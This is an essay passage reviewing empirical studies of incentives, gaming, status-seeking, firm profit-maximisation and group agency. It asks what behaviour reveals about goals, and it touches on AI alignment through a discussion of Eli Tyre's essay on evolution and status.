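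In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test results from Chicago's public schools for signs that teachers had altered their pupils' answers. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and failed to hold up the next, and for unlikely patterns of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. After Chicago attached heavier consequences to the scores in 1996, cheating rose in low-performing classrooms, where the threat was greatest, but not in average or better ones.

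Statistical signs of cheating could come from unusual but honest teaching, so Chicago's school officials retested some classes in 2002 under closer supervision. The suspected classes lost much of their earlier gains, while classes that had improved without suspicious answers kept theirs. Jacob and Levitt's method therefore seems to have identified real cheating, although it would have missed teachers who changed only a few answers.

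In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), Ian Larkin studied sales staff at a large software company, where the commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. A saleswoman expects to close one $1 million deal this quarter and another next quarter, earning $50,000 on each. If she closes both this quarter, she earns $50,000 on the first and $100,000 on the second. Even if she offers the second customer 20% off to sign early, she earns $130,000 in total. The company loses $200,000 in revenue and pays her $30,000 more than if she had waited.

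Larkin found that the sales staff timed their deals for the quarters when closing was worth most to them, and gave customers lower prices in those quarters. He estimated that the mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. Habit could hardly explain this, because the best time to close a deal depended on what else the salesperson had sold that quarter.

Some firms anticipate gaming and try to make it unprofitable. An installer who earns $20 per windscreen might be tempted to rush and fit them badly. Lazear describes how Safelite made any installer responsible for a broken windscreen replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take on more paid work. This worked because bad fitting soon showed up as broken glass and the firm could tell who had done it, whereas bad teaching usually takes longer to show up and is hard to trace to a particular teacher.

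Gaming also makes it harder to infer values from what people do under an incentive scheme. A teacher who alters answer sheets may want a bonus, fear that her school will close, or think the test is unfair to her pupils. Most of Chicago's teachers apparently didn't cheat, but the records don't show which of them were honest and which were afraid of being caught.

### When pay backfires

Lazear studied one firm, where the work was easy to count and people already expected to be paid for it. This evidence is too narrow to support his view that his results "unambiguously refuted" the claim that paying people for results can reduce output. The best-known counterexamples come from settings where money had played little part before.

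Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then worth less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks, with no similar rise at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine some three months later, late collection stayed at the higher level.

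Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt that they were imposing on the teacher until the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have worried about what the centre would do if they were often late, then learned from the fine that the consequence was mild. On both explanations the parents were still pursuing their goals, and the drop in guilt or worry outweighed the fine. The study covered only ten centres in one city, though, and a large enough fine would presumably have reduced lateness.

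In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same researchers gave 160 students 50 questions from an intelligence test. All the students received a flat fee for taking part. Those with no further payment answered 28.4 questions correctly on average, those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer managed only 23.1, and those offered a whole shekel managed 34.7. In a second experiment, schoolchildren went from door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, pairs who kept a sum equal to 1% of what they collected brought in 154, and pairs on 10% brought in 219. (The researchers paid the commission themselves, so the charity lost nothing by it.)

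DellaVigna and Pope's result for the one-cent payment, which came from a much larger sample than Gneezy and Rustichini's, counts against a general rule that tiny payments reduce effort. But DellaVigna and Pope's subjects had come to a website to earn small sums, so they may not have found the low rate insulting. They also weren't working for a good cause, as the children collecting for charity were, so the payment couldn't weaken that motive. It seems likely that small payments can reduce effort when they weaken another reason to act, and that they usually don't when people are there for the money.

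Psychologists call this weakening of other reasons the undermining effect, or crowding out. In a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan found that people who had received an expected, tangible reward for doing an interesting task tended to spend less of their free time on it afterwards. Most of these experiments measured what people did once the reward had stopped, so they don't show that people do less while they are being paid. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while enjoyment of the task better predicted how well they did it.

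Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009), Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar had 87 people in rural India play six games that tested memory, creativity or motor skill. Each person could win at most 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game, and 400 rupees was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. The people playing for the largest sums did worst. In a second experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did better at pressing keys when they could win up to $300 than when they could win up to $30, but worse at finding numbers that added up to ten.

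The researchers argue that high stakes make people anxious, narrow their attention, and lead them to think about movements that are normally automatic. Pressing keys needs only effort, so these effects don't impair it. The samples were small (the second experiment had only 24 students), and the results don't show how common choking is among people who are used to high stakes, such as surgeons.

If the explanation is right, the villagers differed from the parents in Haifa, who could have come on time but chose to come late. The villagers presumably wanted 400 rupees much more than 4 and tried to win them, but wanting the money so much made them perform worse. An observer who assumed that people do better at whatever they value more would conclude that the villagers cared least about the largest prize.

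## Do people pursue status as a goal?

Money often brings respect and vice versa, so a woman who works hard for a promotion may want the salary, the title or both. To tell these motives apart, researchers look for groups in which the best-paid people aren't the most respected, or offer people status that comes with no money.

### Respect, income and belonging

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems useful to them. Status differs from power, because a supervisor who got his job through a relative can make his staff obey him, but they may not respect him. Status also differs from income. In a university research group that a sociologist described in 1954, status depended mainly on technical skill and had nothing to do with pay.

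Anderson and colleagues set four criteria for calling a motive fundamental, and conclude that the desire for status meets all of them. Satisfying the motive must affect people's long-term well-being and health, not only their mood. It must lead to many kinds of goal-directed behaviour in many settings. People must desire the thing they want for its own sake, whereas a desire for ice cream derives from hunger. Finally, the motive must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though some people may feel it more strongly than others.

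Anderson and colleagues' evidence on well-being is fairly strong. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, a person one standard deviation higher in status scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on well-being. When business students left their course for jobs, their well-being rose if they felt more respected than before and fell if they felt less respected. Unemployment also did more harm to people when those around them had jobs, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to a steeper loss of status. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries linked respect to well-being in every region, but its measure of respect included feeling proud of something, and people can be proud of things that nobody else admires.

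But people can enjoy status without pursuing it, just as an unexpected compliment can make someone happy although she did nothing to get it. The review also tests whether people want status for its own sake mainly by checking whether the need to belong explains the desire for status, as some theorists think. Status still predicted well-being among people who felt equally accepted by their group. People might still want status for the money and favours it brings, so experiments that hold those fixed are more informative.

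### Stars for hairdressers

In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) studied hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, whom a public health organisation had recruited to sell female condoms. The 771 who attended training were in four groups, which the researchers had assigned at random by neighbourhood. One group worked as volunteers, one earned 10% of the price of each pack they sold, and one earned 90%. The fourth group earned no money, but for each pack they sold they received a star on a chart like the thermometers charities use to show how much they have raised.

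Over the next year, the volunteers bought an average of about 7 packs to sell, beyond the 12 everyone had to buy at the start. The stylists who earned stars bought 7.7 more. Neither commission made a significant difference on average.

The commissions were small, so the experiment doesn't show that the stylists cared more about stars than about money. Even the larger commission was only 450 kwacha a pack, when a haircut cost about 3,000. The poorest stylists did sell more when they earned a commission, and Ashraf and colleagues expect that a large enough payment would have raised sales more than the stars did.

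The stars seem to have worked partly because other stylists could see them. They had more effect where more nearby salons were taking part, with five extra salons raising the effect by about 5.3 packs. The effect of commissions didn't vary in this way. Stylists with more participating neighbours were also more likely to display their charts. The charts did more than advertise, since sales didn't change when other salons received similar charts showing the average sales of all salons.

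Status was probably not the only attraction, though. The chart's label described it as a measure of the stylist's contribution to the health of the community, so a star could please someone who simply wanted to help. The stars appeared to work better on stylists who had given generously to an HIV charity during training, although the difference could be due to chance. Some stylists also used their neighbours' charts to find successful sellers and ask them for tips.

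### An award for a pseudonym

Gallus (2017), *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested an award that could bring neither money nor a better job. Each month for 11 months, she screened out vandals and advertisers from the new editors of the German-language Wikipedia, then chose 150 of the remaining editors at random to receive an "Edelweiss with Star". A notice appeared on each winner's talk page, and an official page listed the winners by their pseudonyms, so only the winners knew who they really were.

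In the month after the award, 42% of winners were active on Wikipedia, compared with 35% of editors who had passed the same screening but received no award. Some of the extra activity was thank-you messages, but winners were also more likely to edit articles (36% versus 32%). A difference of about three percentage points in general activity remained in the fourth quarter after the award but was no longer significant in the fifth.

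The winners were newcomers who probably hadn't heard of this award, so they had almost certainly not been working towards it. The experiment therefore shows that recognition makes people more likely to stay, not that they joined to get it. Some may have stayed in the hope of winning one of the scheme's higher awards, and others because they felt for the first time that they belonged. Winners were more likely than other newcomers to join discussions with fellow editors, and only 5.8% of them displayed the award on their user page. Gallus points out that more of them may have cared about their reputation but thought displaying the award would look like boasting.

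### Paying for the look of a card

Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2018), in *Status Goods*, came closer to isolating status. They worked with an Indonesian bank that marketed a platinum credit card to high-income customers, and compared demand for the card with demand for a nondescript product that had identical benefits. More people wanted the platinum card, presumably because of what other people would infer about its owner.

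Cardholders' purchases support this. An earlier draft by Rao, Bursztyn and colleagues (2016), also called *Status Goods*, reports that owning a platinum card made people more likely to use it in restaurants, bars and clubs, where others might see it, but had no effect on online purchases. This resembles a devaluation test, because shopping online removes the audience but keeps the card's other benefits. The draft also reports that the demand came from the less rich customers in the sample, who perhaps had more to gain from looking rich.

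People also sometimes give up money for recognition. In another of Ian Larkin's studies, cited by Ashraf and colleagues, software sales staff gave up about $27,000 worth of revenue to earn a gold star and company-wide recognition. But recognition from an employer can lead to promotion, so some of them may have been seeking higher pay later.

### A ranking that lowered performance

If people want status, the prospect of a ranking should make them try harder. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014), in *Awards unbundled*, tested this on trainee health workers in Zambia. According to the research centre J-PAL, the sample was 314 trainees from 162 rural communities on a year-long course. Recognition from the employer and making achievements visible to others both improved performance. Comparing trainees with one another lowered it, especially among less able trainees.

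The drop began when the researchers announced the comparison, so it can't have been only a reaction to bad results. Weaker trainees still had all their other reasons to study, so giving up on a contest they couldn't win doesn't fully explain it either. The researchers suggest that these trainees held back to avoid finding out how able they were. A student who hardly revises can blame a low mark on that rather than on a lack of ability.

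If this is right, the trainees worked less hard because they cared about their standing, so their effort is as misleading a guide to what they wanted as the Indian villagers' scores were.

### Status in forms that evolution never met

Salon charts and platinum cards did not exist when humans evolved, yet people respond to the status they offer. Eli Tyre thinks such examples show something about how people come to want status. His essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* begins with a common story about evolution, in which natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves but did not make people want to leave copies of their genes. Instead, people evolved other wants that used to lead them to do so, such as a liking for sex and sweet food, and they now use contraception and eat sweets that are bad for them.

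One explanation is that evolution can only make people want things close to the senses, such as a sweet taste. Tyre thinks male sexual preferences fit this explanation. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile still finds her attractive.

Status seems different to Tyre because its signs vary between cultures and keep changing, and he can't list any sights or sounds that people want regardless of the prestige attached to them. People recognise status in wealth, technical skill or military success, and spend decades on careers that their ancestors could not have imagined. They even seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre infers that people learn a concept of status from the society around them, and that this concept then guides their planning. Like Romeo when a wall keeps him from Juliet, they find new means when circumstances change, but the outward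 form of status changes too.

Tyre at first called this good news for AI alignment, because evolution seemed to have succeeded in giving people an abstract goal. Several readers objected that evolution had not been aiming at status, so people's desire for it doesn't show that a designer could instil a goal of her choice. Tyre later described the essay as badly written and defended the narrower claim that evolution can sometimes make an organism pursue an abstract concept over many years. He added that this doesn't imply that alignment is easy.

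### One goal or several drives?

Even the narrower claim depends on what counts as status. Suppose a man can spend the evening with his friends or finish a project for work. Seeing his friends could improve his standing among them, and working could earn him a promotion. One reader used this example to argue that status can explain either choice afterwards but can't predict which one he will make. Another replied that status still predicts something, because only a few of the things a person could do would raise it. That is fair only if someone says in advance which things those are. Tyre had a similar worry about his own argument, and wondered if he was "drawing the target around where the arrow landed".

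Other readers pointed out that people put great effort into levelling up video-game characters or following Taylor Swift, with little benefit to themselves. A defender of Tyre's view said that these hobbies also bring status, though not the kind that outsiders respect. That can explain a player whose friends admire her scores, but not someone who plays alone and tells nobody. Defining status broadly enough to include someone who plays alone would make the claim impossible to test.

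Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, offers a different explanation of the same behaviour. He imagines Bob, who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of being a film star. An observer would call both desires status-seeking, but Bob may never have connected them. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive that makes it pleasant to believe that others, particularly their friends and idols, like or admire them. Through general learning, people then discover what brings that feeling, which could be a seat at a table or praise from strangers online.

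Tyre answers that people seek prestige so consistently, and in such varied forms, that they probably have a single concept of it, even if they can't put it into words. Byrnes agrees that Bob is planning in both cases, but says the plans need not share a concept, since the same feeling could make each one attractive separately.

A further comment on Tyre's essay distinguishes using a model of the world and planning over years from having one purpose that matches a precise target. People building careers clearly use such a model and plan years ahead. It's much less clear that their efforts to impress colleagues, please friends and look rich in restaurants all serve one purpose.

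Both accounts predict that people will seek admiration in new places, so more examples of this won't settle the question. A better test would separate the feeling of approval from actual status. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to digital friends that flatter them. Someone who wants other people's respect should lose interest in such flattery once she understands that nobody thinks any better of her. If she keeps returning for it, and not just out of habit, she probably wants the feeling.

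Researchers could also adapt the experiment in which volunteers drank one drink until they were tired of it, by giving a person lasting respect in one part of her life, without her having to work for it, and seeing what she did elsewhere. If she had a single goal of being respected and could get enough of it, she would make less effort everywhere. If she had separate drives to be admired at work and liked by her friends, respect at work would not make her try any less hard with her friends. The award experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they recorded behaviour only in the setting where people received the award.

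The limited evidence favours several drives rather than one. Status and acceptance each predict well-being separately, so people probably want both. The Zambian trainees worked harder when others could see their achievements but less hard when they expected a comparison, which would be odd if they only wanted a higher rank. Bursztyn and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that raising people's self-esteem reduces their demand for status goods, and Gallus cites a laboratory study in which people worked harder for a rank that only they would learn. A private rank doesn't earn respect from others, so some of what looks like status-seeking is probably an attempt to think well of oneself.

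## Do firms and other organisations behave as if they had goals?

Economists usually assume that a firm has a single goal, profit, whereas a person may want money, respect and a good opinion of herself. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that in most economic models, firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and of prices, and they call this an extreme assumption about rationality. Real firms often raise prices when demand rises and cut production when it falls, roughly as the models predict, but a firm could behave like this even if nobody in it were trying to maximise profit.

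### Aiming at profit, surviving, or settling for enough

Luck could make surviving firms look much as they would if their managers aimed at profit and were good at getting it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might admire their foresight, though they were merely lucky. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the traffic would move too, without any driver changing her route. Similarly, firms that lose money eventually close, so the survivors tend to be those whose methods suit the conditions, whatever their managers intended.

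A firm can also survive for a long time through luck rather than skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise be one of the lucky few from a very large starting group.

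Alchian thought that businesspeople, rather than acting at random, copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a customary mark-up, and sometimes stumble on something better by copying badly. He claimed only that surviving firms make some profit, not that they make as much as possible, since a firm can outdo its rivals even if none of them is trying hard.

Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that firms behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course, because those that didn't would be unlikely to stay in business. His analogy was an expert billiard player, who plays as if he knew the mathematics of moving balls, although he has probably never studied it. Friedman saw little point in asking businesspeople how they make decisions, which he compared to asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

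This conclusion follows from Alchian's argument only if competition is so fierce that firms fail if they fall short of the maximum. Even then, firms might survive by doing something else. A firm that hoards cash can outlast a rival that pays generous dividends, although the rival's owners may have done better.

Herbert Simon thought that managers, too, stop searching once they find something satisfactory. Richard Cyert and James March developed his idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). On their account, managers set acceptable targets for sales, stock and profit, follow routines while the firm meets them, and look for a better way when it doesn't. In one department store they studied, the rule for one group of goods was to divide the cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $12 would sell for $19.95. A computer program built from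 such rules predicted about 95% of a sample of the store's ordinary prices to the cent. The rule takes no account of how much customers would pay, but it looks like a way of pursuing profit because it responds to costs.

### Electricity bids in Texas

To test these explanations, a researcher needs to know how much profit a firm could have made. Economists rarely know this, because they usually can't observe a firm's costs. Instead, they often assume that the firm is maximising profit and work out its costs from its prices or bids, much as inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward function by assuming the agent plans perfectly.

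Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, could check the assumption because they had detailed data on generating costs in Texas. Power companies there sell most of their electricity through contracts agreed in advance. The remaining 2–5% goes through a balancing market, in which each firm states how much more or less it would generate at each price. They studied early-evening bids on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003. They used the point where each firm's bids crossed its costs to infer how much power it had already promised, then calculated which bid would have been most profitable in hindsight. A firm scored 100% if it earned as much as that bid would have earned, and 0% if it earned no more than it would have by staying out of the market.

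Reliant, one of the two largest firms, scored 79%, earning $3,422 an hour out of a possible $4,333. The other, TXU, scored 39%, and many smaller firms scored close to zero. Guadalupe Power Partners, for example, scored 6%. On one evening in May 2002, it could adjust its output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour. It should have offered to generate more at prices a little above $28, and to generate less and buy replacement power at prices a little below. Instead, it offered extra power only at $33 or more and cuts only at $11 or less, so it would rarely have traded. An economist who assumed that Guadalupe was maximising profit would have greatly overestimated the cost of changing its output.

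The firms could have bid better despite their uncertainty. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule that responded to rivals' bids from three days earlier, using only information the firms had at the time. It would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for the best bids in hindsight.

But bidding well also costs money. One market participant estimated that a basic trading desk would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year, or about $114 an hour, to run. South Houston Green Power could have gained at most $60 an hour, so it was probably sensible to ignore the market. This explains Guadalupe's bids less well, since it was giving up more than $2,200 in the hour studied, although other hours may have offered less. Firms with more at stake generally did better, which fits managers who aim at profit but focus on bidding only where it is worthwhile. Several bidders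 said they lacked the resources to review their results afterwards, and performance improved by only about ten percentage points a year.

The balancing market was new and small, so a firm could bid badly in it and survive on its contracts. Private ownership didn't seem to matter much either. The city-owned utilities of Brownsville and Bryan scored 50% and 45%, better than TXU. A follow-up paper, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2017), added differences in strategic ability to the model of the market. In effect, this gave each firm its own planner, which the researchers could do because they could compare bids with known costs.

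### Dirty factories and uniform prices

If competition removes badly run firms, large firms that could easily make more money should be rare. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, found several near Mumbai. They recruited 17 textile firms with 28 plants and randomly chose 11 firms to receive four months of free help from management consultants. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, these were large firms by Indian standards, with about 270 employees each. Their factory floors were often dirty, and 19% of the workforce was employed checking and mending faulty cloth.

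The consultants taught 38 standard practices, such as keeping the floor tidy and recording each day's defects. Defects fell by about half, and productivity rose by around 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated that each treated plant made about $325,000 more a year, based on changes in production rather than the firms' accounts. The sample was small, at 17 firms.

The owners may still have been aiming at profit. They hadn't heard of some of the practices and apparently doubted that others would be profitable, so their mistake resembles that of the London commuters who had never tried a better route. The mistake is harder to reconcile with Friedman's argument. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the worse firms stayed open because limits on managers' time made it hard for better firms to expand and take their business.

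Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for American supermarkets, which change thousands of prices every week. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, examined 73 food, drugstore and general merchandise chains, focusing on the 64 that sold food. They estimated how sensitive customers at each store were to price. In their model, if sales fall by *e*% when the price rises by 1%, the most profitable price is the cost of supplying one more item multiplied by *e*/(*e* − 1). In a typical chain, *e* ranged from about 2.22 at stores where customers were less sensitive to 2.81 where they were more sensitive. An item that costs $1 to supply should then sell for $1.82 at the first kind of store and $1.55 at the second. That is a difference of 17%, but the actual difference was about 0.4%.

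DellaVigna and Gentzkow also measured how closely prices followed the model, where 1 would be a perfect response. Across stores in the same chain the response was 0.09, but across chains it was 0.83. Chains with richer customers charged more on average, roughly in line with the model, but each chain charged nearly the same in its poor neighbourhoods as in its rich ones. When 114 stores changed owners, they soon switched to the new owner's prices, although their customers were much the same. The researchers estimate that the median food chain lost $16.1 million a year, or 1.6% of its revenue, by not varying its prices more.

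Some managers said that customers would be angry to find different prices at different branches. If they are right, uniform prices could be the most profitable choice in the long run, and would look like an error only because the model leaves out reputation. DellaVigna and Gentzkow doubt this, because few shoppers in Akron know what the same chain charges in Milwaukee, and chains such as Starbucks vary their prices without much protest. The two economists suspect managerial inertia, which is closer to Cyert and March's routines. Chains that stood to gain more from varying their prices did vary them more, so the routine seems to weaken as it forgoes more profit.

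### Kicking on fourth down

A professional sports team has clearer results than a supermarket and a stronger reason to study them. In American football, a team has four attempts, or downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it is still short after three, it can try again on the fourth, but it loses the ball if it fails. It can instead kick the ball, either to try to score three points or to make the opponents start farther back.

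David Romer's *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006) analysed first-quarter plays from three seasons of the National Football League. That early in a game, a team that wants to win should usually do whatever gives it the best expected lead in points. Romer estimated what possession was worth at each place on the field. Teams rarely went for it on fourth down, so he used third-down plays to estimate their chances of success if they did.

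Suppose a football team is two yards from the goal line. A kick is almost certain to score 3 points. A touchdown is worth about 7, and an attempt succeeds roughly three times in seven, so it also averages 3 points. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents next to their own goal line, a much worse starting position than they get after a successful kick. The team should therefore go for the touchdown.

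Romer found 1,604 fourth downs on which his analysis favoured kicking, and teams kicked on all but nine. On another 1,068, his analysis favoured going for it, but teams kicked on 959. He estimated that better choices would win a team about one extra game every three seasons. His use of third-down plays may have made success look a little too easy, since defences might play differently on fourth down, but the error would have to be very large to explain so many kicks.

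Competition couldn't correct the mistake as long as nearly every coach made it, because no team fell behind its rivals by kicking. Kicking may also serve a coach who cares more about keeping his job than about winning, even though it loses the team points. He will probably be blamed more if he goes for it and fails than if he kicks, as everyone does, and loses. Teams have since become much bolder on fourth down, which suggests that some coaches had been wrong, but going for it may also have become less risky for their jobs.

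### Whose goal is it?

The coach's dilemma shows why it's misleading to treat an organisation's choices as one person's. A decision that looks like the team's mistake may be a success for the coach, just as salespeople who time their deals to earn commission can cost their employer money. Similarly, in some of the supermarket chains, the staff who would have to introduce flexible prices would see little of the benefit. A former retail executive told DellaVigna and Gentzkow how a manager might answer a pricing expert: "if it doesn't solve my job I don't want your science."

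Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition. The sales department wants plenty of stock so that it never disappoints a customer, and the finance department wants little, because stock ties up money. The firm may never settle which matters more. It builds up stock after complaints from customers and runs it down after complaints from the bank. Someone who watched only the warehouse might conclude that the firm's goals kept changing, although each department had wanted the same thing throughout.

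An organisation's views can differ from its members' even when their interests don't conflict. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them reasonably consistently. They show that even honest members who reason perfectly can struggle to give their group consistent beliefs.

Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a second factory. They agree to build it only if there is enough demand (*p*) and the firm can afford it (*q*). Director A accepts both claims, B accepts only *p*, and C accepts only *q*.

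| | *p*: enough demand | *q*: affordable | *p* and *q*: build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views are not. The board accepts that there is demand and that the firm can afford the factory, yet rejects the claim that both are true. If the directors vote on the first two claims separately and act on the results, they build the factory, although two of the three think they shouldn't. If they vote directly on whether to build, they don't build it, although a majority accepts each of the reasons for building.

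A cleverer voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. A theorem List and Pettit published in 2002 covers rules that work for any consistent set of individual opinions, give every member equal weight, and settle each claim in the same way, using only members' opinions on that claim. No such rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. To ensure consistency, a group must relax one of these conditions. The directors could, for example, vote only on *p* and *q* and accept whatever follows.

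List and Pettit conclude that a group can have views of its own, which don't match the majority's view on every question. In their account, the members' opinions and the voting procedure together still determine what the group does, so it needs no separate mind. Some readers may prefer to say that a group such as a company board merely behaves as if it had beliefs. That choice of words matters less for predicting the board's behaviour than whether the directors notice and correct contradictions in their decisions. A board that does so will respond to new information much as a single person would, while a board that takes one majority vote after another may contradict itself indefinitely.

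### From the organisation to its members

An observer who learns that the firm built the factory can infer something about how it makes decisions, and that it probably expected to gain. She can't infer that most directors wanted the factory, because the same three directors with the same opinions would have rejected it under a different procedure. She would need the voting records to learn what each director believed about demand and cost, and even those would not show whether a director wanted profit for its own sake, a larger firm to run, or jobs for the town.

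The firm's behaviour is even weaker evidence of what employees value if they had no vote. A man who works for a tobacco company may dislike the product but need the wages. His staying suggests only that he prefers the job to the alternatives he knows about, perhaps for its pay, hours or location.

An organisation's behaviour is better evidence about its members when they join for a shared purpose and can easily leave. If a choir announces that it will sing only Bach and nearly everyone stays, most of them are probably at least content to sing Bach, though some may come for the company. The link between a town's residents and its electricity company's bids is much weaker. The people of Bryan own a utility that captured 45% of the available profit in the balancing market, but most of them had probably never heard of that market, and they may have cared more about cheap and reliable power than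 about the utility's profit there.

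## Does responding to incentives show that people are partly rational?

Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that if people buy less bread when it becomes more expensive, this doesn't show that they have weighed bread against other things. His shoppers look sensible only because they have a limited amount of money, just as Alchian's travellers looked far-sighted only because the drivers on the wrong roads had run out of petrol.

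### Shoppers who choose at random

Becker imagined shoppers who choose at random, with equal probability, among all the combinations of goods that use up their budget. Suppose each shopper has 12 to spend on bread and milk, and both cost 1. A shopper may buy anything from 0 to 12 loaves, so a large crowd buys 6 loaves each on average. If the price of bread rises to 2, nobody can buy more than 6 loaves. The average then falls to 3, although no shopper has compared bread with milk or looked at the price.

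The shoppers buy less bread only partly because they are poorer. If their budgets rise to 18, they can still afford the old average of 6 loaves and 6 pints of milk. But they can buy between 0 and 9 loaves, so they average 4.5, still fewer than the original 6.

The result also holds when some combinations are more likely than others. Peck (2006) shows that if random shoppers with income *I* spend an average share *a* of it on bread at price *p*, they buy *aI*/*p* loaves on average. If that average share is a third, they would buy an average of 4 loaves at the old price and 2 at the new one. A single shopper with a stable utility function who always spent a third of her budget on bread would buy the same amounts. An observer who saw only the averages could therefore infer a stable preference for bread that none of the random shoppers has.

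Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this. The claim is true if a rational market is one where people buy less of a good when its price rises, but it doesn't mean that goods go to the people who benefit from them most. Among Becker's irrational households, a man who can't digest milk buys as much milk as anyone else.

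Israel Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't got rid of rationality, because Becker assumed that shoppers take prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). If everybody took prices as given, nobody would raise a price when goods ran short. Econlib summarises Kirzner as arguing that at least some people in the market must be acting purposefully.

Econlib adds that Becker's argument works only when a change directly alters people's options. It therefore explains only some of the evidence on incentives. When bread gets more expensive, people can no longer afford some combinations of goods, but a worker whose wage rises can still work the same hours as before. If the bicycle messengers in Zurich had picked their shifts at random, a larger share of the revenue would not have changed the average number they worked. They worked substantially more, so their response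 is better evidence that people pursue goals than a fall in bread sales is.

### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, went further and replaced the human traders in experimental auctions with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that the programs could not buy an item for more than it was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost them. With this restriction alone, the markets achieved close to 100% of the total possible gain from trading.

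An example with one seller and two buyers shows why. Suppose an item costs the seller 3 and is worth 10 to the first buyer and 5 to the second. The total gain is 7 if the first buyer gets it, and only 2 if the second does. The first buyer bids at random up to 10 and the second bids at random up to 5, so any bid above 5 must come from the first. The first buyer will usually get the item, although neither buyer has a strategy.

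An efficient market is therefore weak evidence that its traders are clever. But the ban on losing trades gives each program a value for the item, which real people have to work out for themselves. The result also depends on letting the programs keep making new random offers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed this feature and found that avoiding losses was no longer enough to make the market efficient, and that learning now improved efficiency sharply.

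### Do one person's choices fit together?

Averages and market totals can hide random behaviour, so economists have a stricter test that compares many choices by the same person. Suppose a woman spends 10 a week on soup and salad. The table shows the cost of two baskets in each of two weeks, and which one she buys each week.

| | Price of soup | Price of salad | 4 soups and 2 salads | 2 soups and 4 salads |
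|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 (bought) |

In week 1 she could have bought the basket with more salad for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on extra food. She bought the basket with more soup, so she seems to prefer it. In week 2 she could have bought the basket with more soup for 8, but she spent 10 on the one with more salad. If she likes having more food and her tastes haven't changed, no ranking of the baskets can explain both choices.

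The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out conflicts like this. Let *x*ᵢ be the basket someone chooses at prices *p*ᵢ, and let *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ be what another basket, *x*ⱼ, would cost at those prices. Her choice directly reveals a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ if *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ, because she could have afforded *x*ⱼ. A chain of choices can also reveal a preference. If she picks A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, she reveals a preference for A over C. The axiom requires that if she has revealed a preference for *x*ᵢ over *x*ⱼ in either way, then *p*ⱼ·*x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ⱼ·*x*ᵢ. This means *x*ᵢ must not have been cheaper than *x*ⱼ when she bought *x*ⱼ.

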